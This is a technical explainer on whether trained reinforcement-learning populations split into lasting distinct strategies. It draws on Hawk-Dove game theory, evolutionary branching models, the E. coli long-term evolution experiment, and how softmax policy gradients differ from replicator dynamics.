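# Whether populations of trained policies split into lasting, distinct strategies

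## What it means for a trained population to split

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result (the reward), and adjusts itself so that well-scored actions become more likely. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, for choosing actions based on what the program observes. Engineers often train many policies, such as a team of simulated footballers, the rival bots in a video game, or fifty customised versions of one chatbot. Each of these is a population, meaning a set of policies that train together or separately from a common starting point.

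The members of a trained population may all come to behave alike, or they may split into groups whose behaviour differs more between groups than within them. A split is defined by behaviour rather than by weights, the numbers inside a network, because two networks with quite different weights can act identically wherever their actions affect reward. Two such networks have the same strategy, meaning the same pattern of behaviour that affects reward.

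Much of the theory about splits comes from game theory by way of biology, and game theory calls reward "payoff". *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives a short dictionary between game theory and reinforcement learning. A player is an agent. A pure strategy is a deterministic policy, which gives a single action probability 1. A mixed strategy spreads probability over several actions, so an agent using it may act differently in identical situations. The dictionary also equates policy with strategy, as most of the literature does. It is useful to keep the two apart here, because otherwise networks that differ only in their weights would count as diverse.

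Self-play is training in which a policy plays against copies of itself. Albrecht and colleagues call this "policy self-play" because other writers use "self-play" for any training in which all agents run the same learning algorithm.

Agents share weights when a single network chooses actions for all of them and learns from all their experience. An update based on one agent's experience therefore also changes how the others behave.

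Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of other data. It can adjust all of the model's weights, or it can leave them frozen and train only an adapter, which is a small set of added weights. Adapters let many variants share one base model.

### Four kinds of population

In the simplest kind of population, agents learn together and each has its own weights. The usual version is called independent learning, in which every agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of its environment, which changes as they learn. This setup does not force the agents to become either alike or different.

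Agents that share one set of weights are less able to develop distinct strategies. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe sharing as the traditional choice for learning teams. It speeds up training but makes agents respond alike to the same situation. In their simulated five-a-side football, each player on some teams had an individual component on top of the shared one. Those teams developed a goalkeeper that stayed in its own goal area and waited for attackers. Fully shared teams could not develop one, because every player would do the same thing in the same position.

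Agents that share weights can still split into distinct strategies. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all agents use the same weights, but each agent's input includes a label identifying that agent, so the network can learn one response for agent 3 and another for agent 7. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) outlines the same method with an agent's genotype as the label, so that one large network holds several policies.

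Developers of language-model systems face the same choice. The training framework *UnityMAS-O* (2026) lets them train one model for all roles, a separate model for each role, or a shared model for each group of related roles. Separate models encourage specialisation but use more memory and computation. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) directly compares shared and separate adapters for two roles, a searcher and a generator, on the language model Qwen3-8B. The shared adapter did slightly better early in training, but the separate adapters later overtook it and their lead kept growing. The paper attributes this to specialisation and less interference between the two objectives. However, its curves measure answer accuracy, not how far the adapters' behaviour diverged, and the two roles had different jobs from the start.

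A population can also change without any member learning anything, if the trainer copies good members over bad ones. Population-based training combines copying with learning. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as two loops: in the inner loop a group of agents learns, and the outer loop selects the fittest few policies and replicates them. Each copy erases whatever was distinctive about the policy it overwrites. (Albrecht and colleagues use the same name more widely, for training against a range of opponents that includes a policy's own past versions.)

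Finally, a developer may train variants separately from one base model, for example fifty adapters, each on one customer's documents. One variant's behavior has no effect on another's reward during training, so any pressure that keeps the variants different has to come from each one's own task or data.

### Hawk-Dove

Where policies do meet, a strategy may have a high payoff while it is rare but a low one once it is common. Biologists call this frequency dependence, meaning that a strategy's payoff depends on how many others in the population use each strategy. Leimar and McNamara (2023) explain in *Game theory in biology* that the best behaviour for an individual depends on the behaviour of others.

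The standard small example is Hawk-Dove. Two animals meet over food, and each either fights for it (Hawk) or gives way to a fighter (Dove). A Hawk takes everything from a Dove, two Doves share, and two Hawks injure each other. The row player earns:

| | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Bouteiller and colleagues use this table with any negative number f for the fight. In the older biological notation, the food is worth V = 2 and a fight costs C = 4, so two Hawks each get (V − C)/2 = −1. Leimar and McNamara point out that John Maynard Smith and George Price's 1973 paper, often cited as the game's source, used a different model, in which the winning strategy was to retaliate.

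Take a large population whose members meet at random, and let q be the share of Hawk among all the actions they play. Then:

- Hawk earns −q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 3q
- Dove earns 0 + (1 − q) = 1 − q

Hawk earns more than Dove when 2 − 3q is larger than 1 − q, which is true when q is below 1/2. Dove earns more when q is above 1/2, and both earn 1/2 when q = 1/2. If the payoff from a fight is f instead of −1, the two strategies earn the same at q = 1/(1 − f), so more harmful fights mean fewer Hawks. For example, f = −2 gives q = 1/3.

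Half Hawk is also a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If everyone else plays Hawk half the time, a player earns 1/2 on average whatever it does. The equilibrium is symmetric because all players use the same strategy. A single pair of players has two further equilibria, in which one always plays Hawk and the other always plays Dove. Players would do better than in the symmetric equilibrium if they all played Dove, earning 1 each instead of 1/2, but a lone Hawk among them would earn 2.

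### One average, three populations

The calculation fixes the share of Hawk actions and leaves open who plays them. Suppose that one member plays Hawk with probability p while the share in the whole population is q. Its expected payoff is

p(2 − 3q) + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − q + p(1 − 2q).

At q = 1/2 the last term vanishes, and every p from 0 to 1 earns the same 1/2. Three very different populations can therefore sit at the same equilibrium:

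- Every member plays Hawk half the time.
- Half of the members always play Hawk and the other half always play Dove.
- The members are spread evenly between the extremes, with as many near p = 0.1 as near 0.5 or 0.9.

In all three populations, recording one action from each member will show about half Hawks, and a quarter of all meetings will be fights. Telling the populations apart requires watching the same member repeatedly. A mixer that plays Hawk with probability one half has about a one in a thousand chance of playing it ten times in a row, while a committed Hawk always does.

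Biologists have long known about this ambiguity. Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, contrasted a complex population of simple individuals with a simple population of individuals whose behaviour varies, and noted that some theories treat the two as equivalent. Orzack and Hines (2005), in *The Evolution of Strategy Variation*, observed that some models predict only the population's overall mixture, which one strategy or several could produce equally well. A theory that predicts only that half of all actions will be Hawk therefore does not predict a split.

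Only the second population has split. The first contains no groups. The third is less obvious, and it shows why the definition needs to be applied with some care.

### Three tests of a lasting split

The first test is separation. Members of different groups must differ more than members of the same group, and there must be a gap between the groups. Committed Hawks and committed Doves pass, since the difference in p is 0 within each group and 1 between them. An evenly spread population fails because it has no gap. If it is divided at p = 1/2, two members from opposite halves differ by 1/2 on average, and two from the same half by only 1/6, but the dividing point is arbitrary. Members at 0.49 and 0.51 land in different groups although they are nearly identical, and each differs far more from members at the far end of its own half. An average over the population does not show whether there is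 a gap. The measure that Bettini and colleagues use, the mean distance over all pairs of agents, can be the same for an even spread and a split.

Second, the difference has to persist through further training, because two groups that differ in the middle of a run may later merge. But persistence is weaker evidence than it looks. *Evolutionary games* (2018) analyzes Hawk-Dove with mixed strategies in the usual biological model, which has no chance events. In this case, every strategy present at the start remains indefinitely, so the variety at the end comes from the choice of starting strategies.

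A third test, called return, checks whether the difference between groups comes back after they are disturbed slightly and training resumes. If payoffs restore the difference, it is maintained. A difference that persists only because nothing in training removes it is unmaintained, and a series of small chance changes can erase it. Variants that train separately are tested one at a time, by perturbing a variant, continuing its own training, and checking whether its old behaviour reappears.

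A population split evenly between committed Hawks and committed Doves returns to that split after a disturbance to the overall Hawk share, but not necessarily after one that leaves the share unchanged. If 5 per cent of the population switches from Dove to Hawk, the Hawk share rises to 0.55, and Hawks earn 0.35 while Doves earn 0.45. Any rule that copies the better earner will bring the share back to one half. If instead half-and-half mixers replace equal numbers of Hawks and Doves, 5 per cent of the population each, Hawk is still played half the time and everybody still earns 1/2, so nothing pushes the mixers out. The replacement could be repeated until no committed players were left, without ever creating a payoff difference that would reverse it.

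The payoffs of Hawk-Dove maintain the population's share of Hawk actions. They maintain a split between Hawk policies and Dove policies only if a single policy cannot mix the two actions, and neural networks generally can.

Whether the split lasts then depends on chance as well as payoffs. *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers, 2026) models a finite population of Hawks, Doves and mixers, who play each action half the time. Two individuals meet at random and one replaces the other; the one whose strategy earns more is slightly more likely to do the replacing. The population quickly reaches a composition in which half of all actions are Hawk. It then drifts (changes through random sampling) among the compositions with that average until either only mixers remain or only Hawks and Doves do.

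The wandering is biased towards the mixers. Under a formula that Nunn and colleagues derive, mixers that start as one of three equal thirds have about a one-half chance of taking over, against one third if the movement along the line were unbiased. In large populations this chance does not depend on population size, which contradicts an older expectation that mixers would almost surely win. Once only Hawks and Doves remain, the split is very durable, and the time until one of the two dies out grows exponentially with population size. A single mixer that arrives later still has a small chance of taking over, roughly proportional to one over the population size, while the reverse change is vanishingly rare. If new types keep appearing and these three are the only ones possible, Nunn and colleagues expect the mixers to dominate.

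Under this copying rule, Hawks and Doves form a lasting split by the test of persistence, but by the test of return they do so only as long as no mixers appear. A different learning rule can give a different answer for the same payoffs. In simulations by Bouteiller and colleagues, a policy that learned by self-play settled on the equilibrium mix, while separate learners gradually became nearly pure Hawks and Doves.

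## How evolutionary theory predicts a split

The payoffs of Hawk-Dove allow a population to split but don't cause it to. Other payoffs do cause a uniform population to split, and biologists can identify them in advance. In this process, called evolutionary branching, selection first moves a population to one trait value, then splits it there into two types that diverge. *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching* (Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues, 1998) sets out the conditions for branching.

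### A rare variant among residents

In the model, each individual has a single numerical trait, such as the size of a bird's beak. Individuals reproduce without mating, and offspring inherit their parent's trait value except for an occasional small, random change. At the start, all individuals, called the residents, have the same value, x. Their number has settled at the level where births balance deaths, so their growth rate is zero.

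Now a single variant appears with a slightly different value, y. It is too rare to change the conditions the residents have created, and almost every individual it meets is a resident. Its long-term growth rate under those conditions is its invasion fitness, s(y, x). The variant dies out if this rate is negative and can spread if it is positive, although a lone individual may still die by chance before it reproduces.

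A variant identical to the residents grows at their rate, so s(x, x) = 0. For a variant very close to them, invasion fitness is therefore roughly a slope multiplied by a distance:

s(y, x) ≈ D(x) · (y − x)

The slope D(x) is the selection gradient. Where it is positive, a variant with a slightly higher trait value can invade. The residents cannot recover once they are rare, so the variant replaces them. Repeated replacements move the population in small steps until it is close to a value x* where the gradient is zero. Geritz and colleagues call x* an evolutionarily singular strategy.

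### Being drawn in and being invaded

Near x* the slope is too small to decide which variants spread, and the outcome depends on curvature. The test uses two second derivatives of s(y, x), evaluated where x and y both equal x*:

- a is the second derivative with respect to the resident's trait, x.
- b is the second derivative with respect to the variant's trait, y.

Selection draws the population to x* if a > b, because the gradient is then positive below x* and negative above it, and successful variants lie closer to x* than the residents they replace. If b > 0, x* is a minimum of invasion fitness, so variants with any neighbouring trait value can invade a population already at x*.

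Branching requires both a > b and b > 0. If a > b but b is negative, the population arrives at x* and stays there as a single type. If b is positive but larger than a, the population moves away from x* and does not split there.

A population can arrive at the worst trait value in the neighbourhood even though each new variant did better than the residents it replaced, because payoffs change as the population's trait value changes. Once all the residents have the trait value x*, that value may be the most crowded.

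### Mutual invasibility

Two types are mutually invasible if each can invade a population of the other, meaning s(y, x) and s(x, y) are both positive. Payoffs then maintain the mixture, because whichever type becomes rare starts to grow again. Such pairs exist close to x* whenever a + b > 0, which is true at every branching point.

Coexistence alone does not make the two types diverge. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are coexisting residents close to x*. Geritz and colleagues show that the invasion fitness of a new variant y is then proportional to

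b · (y − x₁) · (y − x₂).

If b is negative, this is positive only for values between the two residents. Intermediate variants invade and replace the residents, so the two types move closer together until only one remains. If b is positive, only variants outside the pair can invade. A successful one replaces the resident nearest to it, so the gap between the two types widens with each invasion.

### Why a fixed ranking cannot produce a split

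Evolution is often pictured as a population climbing a hill on a fixed fitness landscape, where each trait value x has its own growth rate, f(x), whatever the rest of the population does. The invasion fitness of y against x is then f(y) − f(x), so if y can invade x, x cannot invade y, and the best type takes over. The second derivatives lead to the same conclusion. On a fixed landscape a = −b, so a > b only if b is negative, which means that any value that attracts the population also resists invasion.

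Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disc Game Dynamics* that this picture is often misleading, because selection in nature is almost always frequency-dependent. The population's objective therefore changes as the population does.

Frequency dependence is necessary for branching but not sufficient. According to Geritz and colleagues, individuals must also affect one another through at least two features of the environment, such as the amounts of two different foods. If they interact only through the amount of one food, the type that can survive on the least of it displaces all the others.

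The variant's payoff must also be a curved function of its own trait, which it isn't in Hawk-Dove. If the trait is the probability of playing Hawk, a variant y among residents x earns (y − x)(1 − 2x) more than they do. This is linear in y, so b = 0, while a = 4. Selection moves the population to x = 1/2 and then stops. Geritz and colleagues exclude all such games, in which a mixed strategy's payoff is the weighted average of the payoffs to its pure actions.

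### Competition along a resource axis

The best-known model that does branch comes from Dieckmann and Doebeli (1999), in *On the Origin of Species by Sympatric Speciation*. In their illustration, birds with different beak sizes eat different sizes of seed. Medium seeds are the most plentiful, and birds compete most with others whose beaks are like their own. Two bell-shaped (Gaussian) curves describe this:

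- K(x) = K₀ exp(−(x − x₀)² / 2σ_K²) is the number of birds that the seeds could support if every bird had beak size x. It is highest at x₀, and σ_K measures the spread of resources.
- C(x − y) = exp(−(x − y)² / 2σ_C²) is the strength of competition between birds with beak sizes x and y. It is 1 for identical birds and falls as they become less alike, and σ_C measures the width of competition.

A population with beak size x settles at K(x) birds. A rare variant y competes with them at the reduced strength C(x − y), and its own food could support K(y). Its invasion fitness is

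s(y, x) = r [1 − C(x − y) K(x) / K(y)],

where r is the birth rate. The selection gradient works out as −r(x − x₀)/σ_K², which always points towards x₀. Once the population is there, the second derivative for the variant is

b = r (1/σ_C² − 1/σ_K²).

This is positive exactly when σ_C < σ_K, so the population splits if competition is narrower than the spread of resources. A bird that moves away from x₀ finds less food but escapes some competitors, and the split occurs when the benefit of reduced competition outweighs the loss of food.

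For a case on each side of the threshold, let x₀ = 0, K₀ = 500, σ_K = 1 and r = 1. Dieckmann and Doebeli used these values in their simulations, with σ_C = 0.4. A variant at 0.2 has food for 490 birds and faces competition equivalent to 441, so its growth rate is 1 − 441/490, or about +0.10. If σ_C is 1.5 instead, the variant faces competition equivalent to 496 birds, and its growth rate is about −0.01. The same model gives growth rates for other rare types:

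| Rare type | Residents | Growth rate if σ_C = 0.4 | Growth rate if σ_C = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.011 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.39 | +0.035 |
| 0 | −0.2 and 0.2 | −0.077 | +0.011 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 and 0.2 | +0.089 | −0.014 |

Types at −0.2 and 0.2 can coexist whether competition is narrow or broad. Under narrow competition, a newcomer at 0 fails and one at 0.3 succeeds, so the pair moves apart. Under broad competition, the newcomer at 0 succeeds, and the pair eventually collapses into one type.

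If σ_C is extremely large, every bird competes equally with every other. Competition then depends only on the total number of birds, so the types again have a fixed ranking, and the type at x₀ wins.

A population can also split more than once. Geritz and colleagues analyse a habitat with three equally large kinds of patch, whose best trait values are −d, 0 and d. Offspring land in patches at random, and their survival falls along a bell curve of width σ as their trait moves away from the patch's best value. A single generalist type persists while d/σ is below 1.22. Between 1.22 and 2.10 the population splits into two types, and above 2.10 it ends up with three, one for each patch.

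A stable combination of three types exists once d/σ reaches 1.93, but a population that starts with one or two types can reach it by small steps only once d/σ passes 2.10. Between these values, the final number of groups can depend on which types were present at the start.

### What the prediction assumes

The calculation depends on several assumptions about how a population changes:

- Types reproduce in proportion to their payoff. A type that does better than the rest leaves more copies, as in the replicator equation, which ties the growth of a type's share to its payoff advantage.
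- Inheritance is nearly faithful. Dieckmann and Doebeli found that random mating prevents branching at every setting of σ_C and σ_K, because parents from the two extremes keep producing intermediate offspring. The split returns if individuals evolve a preference for mates like themselves.
- Mutations are small and rare. The population moves gradually, and it settles down after each invasion before the next variant appears.
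- The population is large. A variant's average growth rate then predicts its fate reasonably well, and a newcomer hardly alters the conditions around it.
- Unfit types go extinct. The gap between the groups opens because the types in the middle disappear.

Some of these assumptions matter less than others. In simulations by Geritz and colleagues, new variants often arrived before the population had settled, but the outcome was qualitatively the same. The predictions also held fairly well with larger mutations.

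Making mutations smaller is a more serious problem. Many models treat evolution as smooth movement along the selection gradient, in infinitely small steps. Geritz and colleagues point out that branching does not occur in such models. The region around x* in which two types can coexist is about as wide as a single mutation. As the steps shrink, the region shrinks to a point, which a smoothly moving population approaches but never reaches.

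The test also covers only one trait at a time. According to Geritz and colleagues, when several traits evolve together, the condition for selection to move a population to x* becomes ambiguous.

### Slow branching and loss by chance

A predicted split may take a long time to begin. The gradient is zero at x*, so a variant's advantage there is only about half of b times the square of its distance from x*. In Dieckmann and Doebeli's model, a typical mutation changes the trait by 1/20, which gives a growth rate of about 0.0066 when σ_C = 0.4.

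When r = 1, a lone variant's chance of surviving early extinction is about the same number, so more than 99 in 100 such variants die out. In a population of 500 with one mutation per thousand births, one that survives would appear roughly once every 300 generations.

Closer to the threshold, selection is too weak to matter in a population of this size. With σ_C = 0.95, the advantage falls to about 0.00014. A variant with no advantage has a 1 in 500 chance of taking over by drift, which is about fifteen times larger than that advantage. The condition σ_C < σ_K still holds, but for a long time chance largely determines which variants spread.

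Chance can also undo a split that has just begun. Two types that differ by a single mutation have almost the same growth rate, so selection only weakly restores the rarer one. If one of them dies out, the population is uniform again and cannot split until another successful variant appears.

But drift sometimes helps a population split. Dieckmann and Doebeli also simulated birds that choose mates by a marker, such as colour, that has no effect on feeding. Chance associations between marker and beak size led to a preference for similar mates, which strengthened the associations until the population split. In their example this took about 1,150 generations, compared with 200 when birds chose mates by beak size. Because the process depends on drift, it is less likely in very large populations.

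### Bacteria in a flask

The longest test of whether competition keeps types distinct uses *E. coli*, a gut bacterium. Richard Lenski and colleagues started twelve populations from nearly identical cells in 1988. Every day, researchers transfer about 1 per cent of each population to a fresh flask containing a little glucose. The bacteria reproduce by dividing, without mating, so each new cell inherits a nearly exact copy of its parent's DNA.

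Several strains of microbes can coexist in a well-mixed flask with only one sugar, where we would expect one strain to take over. *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs*, a review of this research, describes the coexistence as unexpected. Researchers discovered it by accident when they noticed that some cells grew into large colonies and others into small ones.

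In *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017) sequenced the DNA of all twelve populations every 500 generations. *Evolution in an unchanging environment* (Markov, 2017), a popular account of the results, reports that at least nine of the twelve had divided into lineages that interacted ecologically without displacing each other. Each lineage continued to evolve.

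*Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* reports that the large-colony and small-colony strains coexisted for more than 14,000 generations, and attributes this to a second food that the bacteria produce themselves. Fast-growing cells release acetate as they consume glucose, but they are slow to switch to acetate when the glucose runs out. This allows cells that grow more slowly but switch sooner to persist alongside them. The flask therefore contains two foods even though the researchers add only one, which meets the requirement for at least two environmental variables.

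Two lineages can also appear to coexist stably when one is very slowly replacing the other, or when new mutations keep preventing the losing lineage from dying out. *Parallel Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Diversification in Escherichia coli* describes a way to distinguish these cases from stable coexistence. In a separate experiment, a mutation spread rapidly through one of two lineages, which indicates a strong advantage. If that advantage had not depended on frequency, the mutation would have spread through the whole population. Instead, it levelled off once it had taken over its own lineage, although no new mutation had appeared to stop it.

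Researchers have also taken one strain out of a coexisting pair from Lenski's populations and let it evolve alone. It consistently split into two strains again, and frequency dependence again kept both in the flask. This is a harsher version of the return test because it removes a whole group. The new strain shared several growth traits with the removed one but differed in how it survived after the food ran out.

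These results support mutual invasibility better than the full branching account, in which a population moves gradually to x* and splits there. In *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick (2015) tracked 42 mutations through the first 20,000 generations of one population. Several beneficial mutations often competed at once, contrary to the assumption that each invasion finishes before the next begins.

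Two lineages in that population coexisted for more than 6,000 generations, and Maddamsetti and colleagues found evidence that frequency dependence had kept either from eliminating the other. One lineage then gained at least nine more mutations and drove the other extinct. Payoffs that maintain a difference for thousands of generations can therefore stop maintaining it when one group improves enough.

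## How gradient training differs from reproduction and selection

In the branching model, a population changes because some types leave more copies than others. In gradient training, each learner adjusts its own policy in the direction that raises its expected reward fastest, and no learner is copied or removed during the run. The equations for the two processes are still closely related, but a choice between two actions is enough to show how they differ.

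### Same direction, different speeds

Let p be the share of a population that plays the first action, or the probability that a single policy plays it. Let D be the first action's payoff minus the second's.

Under the replicator equation, a type's share grows at a rate equal to the share times the type's payoff advantage over the population average. That average already includes the first action with weight p, so the first action beats it by only (1 − p)D. The share therefore changes at the rate

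p(1 − p)D.

A policy gradient changes p indirectly, by changing the scores, called logits, that the network gives each action. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. With two actions, p depends only on the gap z between the logits: p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A small increase in z raises p by about p(1 − p) times that increase.

Expected reward rises by D per unit of p. It therefore rises by p(1 − p)D per unit of the first logit and falls by the same amount per unit of the second. Training moves each logit in proportion to its own slope, so the gap between them grows at the rate 2p(1 − p)D. The softmax then converts this into a change in p, which multiplies it by p(1 − p) again:

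2p²(1 − p)²D.

Both rules move p in the same direction, but the policy gradient slows far more as p nears 0 or 1. In the table, D = 1, and the last two columns give the time each rule takes to raise p to 0.5.

| p | Replicator rate | Policy-gradient rate | Replicator time to 0.5 | Policy-gradient time to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.016 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
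| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.000196 | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.000002 | 6.9 | 506 |

As p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the replicator rate falls by a factor of about 25 (0.25/0.0099) and the policy-gradient rate by a factor of about 640 (0.125/0.000196). A policy-gradient learner that has almost settled on one action therefore barely changes, even when the other action has become clearly better. Two groups of such learners can look like a lasting split only because both change so slowly.

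### Removing the slowdown

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, trace the problem to the extra factor of the action's own probability. They remove it with a one-line change that skips the softmax when computing the gradient, so each logit moves in proportion to its action's payoff advantage over the average. With two actions, the gap between the logits then grows at the rate D, and p changes at the rate p(1 − p)D, which is the replicator equation.

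Hennes and colleagues illustrate the slowdown with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The opponent shows heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. Regret measures how far a learner falls short of the best single action in hindsight. With the ordinary softmax gradient, regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even when the step size was tuned for each length of game. When they added a third action that always loses, regret grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds. With Hedge, a step-by-step version of the replicator rule, regret stayed constant.

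A learner usually observes the reward only of the action it took, so the algorithm divides by that action's probability, p, to make up for how rarely it tries the action. In the ordinary softmax gradient, an extra factor of p cancels this division. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that the corrected rule's updates vary more because it lacks this factor. They propose a method between the two. The paper on the game-learning library *OpenSpiel* (2019) lists the absence of this factor as a practical benefit.

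The slowdown is specific to one common way of writing a policy and computing its gradient. If two groups of near-certain policies persist under the ordinary update rule, retraining them under the corrected rule can show whether payoffs or slow learning kept them apart.

### Learners are not types

In the replicator equation, p describes a population whose members never change, whereas in the policy gradient it describes one learner's action probabilities. Bouteiller and colleagues point out that a single policy-gradient learner behaves like a population of non-learning players, each committed to one action. Galstyan (2018), in *Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi-Agent Learning*, applies the same correspondence to agents that learn action values, treating the probabilities in each agent's strategy as population shares.

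If the replicator equation predicts a stable population of half Hawks and half Doves, the matching prediction for one learner is a policy that plays Hawk half the time, not a group of learners split between Hawks and Doves. Separate learners correspond to separate populations, each evolving in response to the others, and the equations for several populations can have a different outcome.

Gradient training also doesn't remove any learners from the population. In the branching model, a gap opens because the intermediate types go extinct, whereas among learners it opens only if the intermediate ones change strategy.

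Separate learners move apart if reward has the right curvature. Suppose that each learner has its own weights and one trait, and that reward near x* has the same shape as invasion fitness. The learners' average trait then moves to x* if a > b, and the distance between any two learners grows at a rate of b times its current size. If b > 0, small initial differences are enough to produce a split. The two conditions for branching therefore carry over to separate learners, although gradient training widens the gap instead of reproduction and selection.

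The split also begins sooner under gradient training, because gradient updates are directed and mutations are random. In the bird model, a typical mutation near x* has such a small advantage that hundreds of generations may pass before one survives. With σ_C = 0.4, however, the growth rate already has a slope of about 0.26 at a distance of 1/20 from x*. A gradient learner follows that slope, using estimates that are noisy but point uphill on average. But because a gradient measures only the immediate slope, the learner can miss a strategy on the far side of a dip in reward, which a large mutation can reach directly.

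In gradient training, earning more reward also doesn't give a policy more copies. Under the replicator equation, a type that earns more becomes more common, so a mixture can stay unchanged only if all its types earn the same. Gradient learners stop changing when none of them can improve its own reward by a small adjustment, even if their rewards are very unequal. Bouteiller and colleagues consider Hawk-Dove learners that keep the same partner throughout training, and conclude that every pair would end up as one Hawk and one Dove. With the payoffs used earlier, the Hawk earns 2 and the Dove earns 0. The Dove stays a Dove because fighting back would earn it −1, whereas a rule that copied the higher earner would turn it into a Hawk.

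### One set of weights, one strategy

When all agents run the same network and nothing in the input tells them apart, there is only one policy to train. Variety can exist only as different ways that policy might respond. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) studies how reinforcement learning affects this kind of variety.

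Barzdukas and colleagues trained the small language model Gemma 3 1B to answer multiple-choice questions in one of two named personas. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The questions were otherwise identical. After this stage the model chose each persona about half the time. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only, and the model came to answer as Alice practically every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A questions and fell from 0.40 to zero on B questions.

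They also analyse an idealised version in which the components never change, each has a fixed expected reward, and training adjusts only the softmax weights between them. Every component with less than the highest expected reward disappears. If several components tie for the highest, the ratio between their weights keeps growing in favour of whichever started with the most weight.

When two strategies earn the same reward, the replicator equation keeps the ratio between their weights fixed, while the softmax gradient increases the larger one's lead. Suppose that two components with weights 0.5 and 0.3 both earn 1, and a third with weight 0.2 earns 0. The average is 0.8, which the two better components exceed by 0.2. Under the replicator equation, both grow by the same proportion, so their ratio stays at 5 to 3. Under the softmax gradient, their logits rise at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.3 × 0.2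 = 0.06, so the ratio grows. Within one network, a strategy with an accidental early lead can therefore eliminate an equally good one.

The rewards in that analysis are fixed, but in Hawk-Dove self-play each action yields less reward as it becomes more common, so both actions persist. They persist as a mixture within one policy, not as a split into distinct strategies.

### Two hundred thousand learners

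Bouteiller and colleagues simulated populations of 200,000 learners to see what happens when every learner adapts. Each learner had its own softmax policy over two or three actions, and the starting policies were scattered around an even mixture. At every step, the program paired all the learners at random, and each took one gradient step on its expected payoff against its partner's current policy. Partners then separated, and no learner was copied or removed.

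One set of populations used the plain policy gradient, which Bouteiller and colleagues call naive because it treats the partner as fixed. Another set used learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA). A LOLA learner assumes that its partner is about to take a naive gradient step and accounts for how its own policy will affect that step.

The tests used Hawk-Dove, Stag Hunt and Rock-Paper-Scissors. In Stag Hunt, two players who hunt a stag together each earn s, which is greater than 1. A player who hunts a stag alone earns 0, and a player who hunts a hare always earns 1. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a win gives 1, a loss gives −1 and a draw gives 0.

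| Game | Rule | One policy in self-play | 200,000 separate learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Naive | Hare from most starting points | All Hare |
| Stag Hunt | LOLA | Stag from most starting points | All Stag |
| Hawk-Dove | Naive | The equilibrium mixture | Mostly near-pure Hawks and Doves |
| Hawk-Dove | LOLA | Hawk 70% of the time | Mostly near-pure Hawks and Doves |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | Naive | Spirals slowly away from the even mixture | Three near-pure groups |
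| Rock-Paper-Scissors | LOLA | Spirals quickly in to the even mixture | All play the even mixture |

Populations playing Stag Hunt never split. The payoff from hunting stag rises as more others do it, so under both rules everyone settled on the same action, and only which action they settled on differed. When half of all actions are Stag, hunting stag has a payoff of s/2, which is higher than the payoff from hunting hare only if s exceeds 2. This explains why naive learners that started near an even mixture stopped hunting stag. In mixed populations with s = 1.8, LOLA learners brought everyone to Stag only if they made up more than 86 per cent of the population. This threshold fell to zero at s = 2.

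In Hawk-Dove, the policies of separate learners moved apart under both rules, and their average matched the equilibrium. They moved so slowly that after 10,000 steps it was still unclear whether all the learners would end up with pure strategies. LOLA learners committed to an action faster at first, but their average policy took longer to settle. When Bouteiller and colleagues mixed the two kinds of learner, both kinds appeared among the Hawks and among the Doves.

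Naive learners in Rock-Paper-Scissors formed three groups of equal size. After about 4,000 steps, chance made the groups slightly unequal, and a few learners began switching to whichever action beat the largest group. That action then became the most common, and the cycle repeated. Populations with LOLA learners formed no groups. The whole population settled on the even mixture of the three actions, including when 70 per cent of its members were naive.

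Bouteiller and colleagues warn that the average policy ends up near an equilibrium only because they match partners at random. With fixed pairs in Hawk-Dove, half the learners would be Hawks regardless of the payoff from a fight. With random matching, a fight payoff of f = −2 lowers the average policy's probability of playing Hawk to one-third.

### Why learners specialise without a reward for it

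Hawk-Dove fails the test for branching because a player's expected payoff is linear in its own probability of playing Hawk. If two learners move equally far in opposite directions from the equilibrium mixture, a linear payoff neither rewards them both, as an upward-curving payoff would, nor penalises them both, as a downward-curving one would.

The learners specialise anyway because of how they learn. Bouteiller and colleagues explain how this happens in Rock-Paper-Scissors. Early in training, the learners' strategies change erratically because they meet partners of every kind. Eventually each learner comes close to a pure strategy, where its gradient towards the other actions is almost zero, so it gets stuck.

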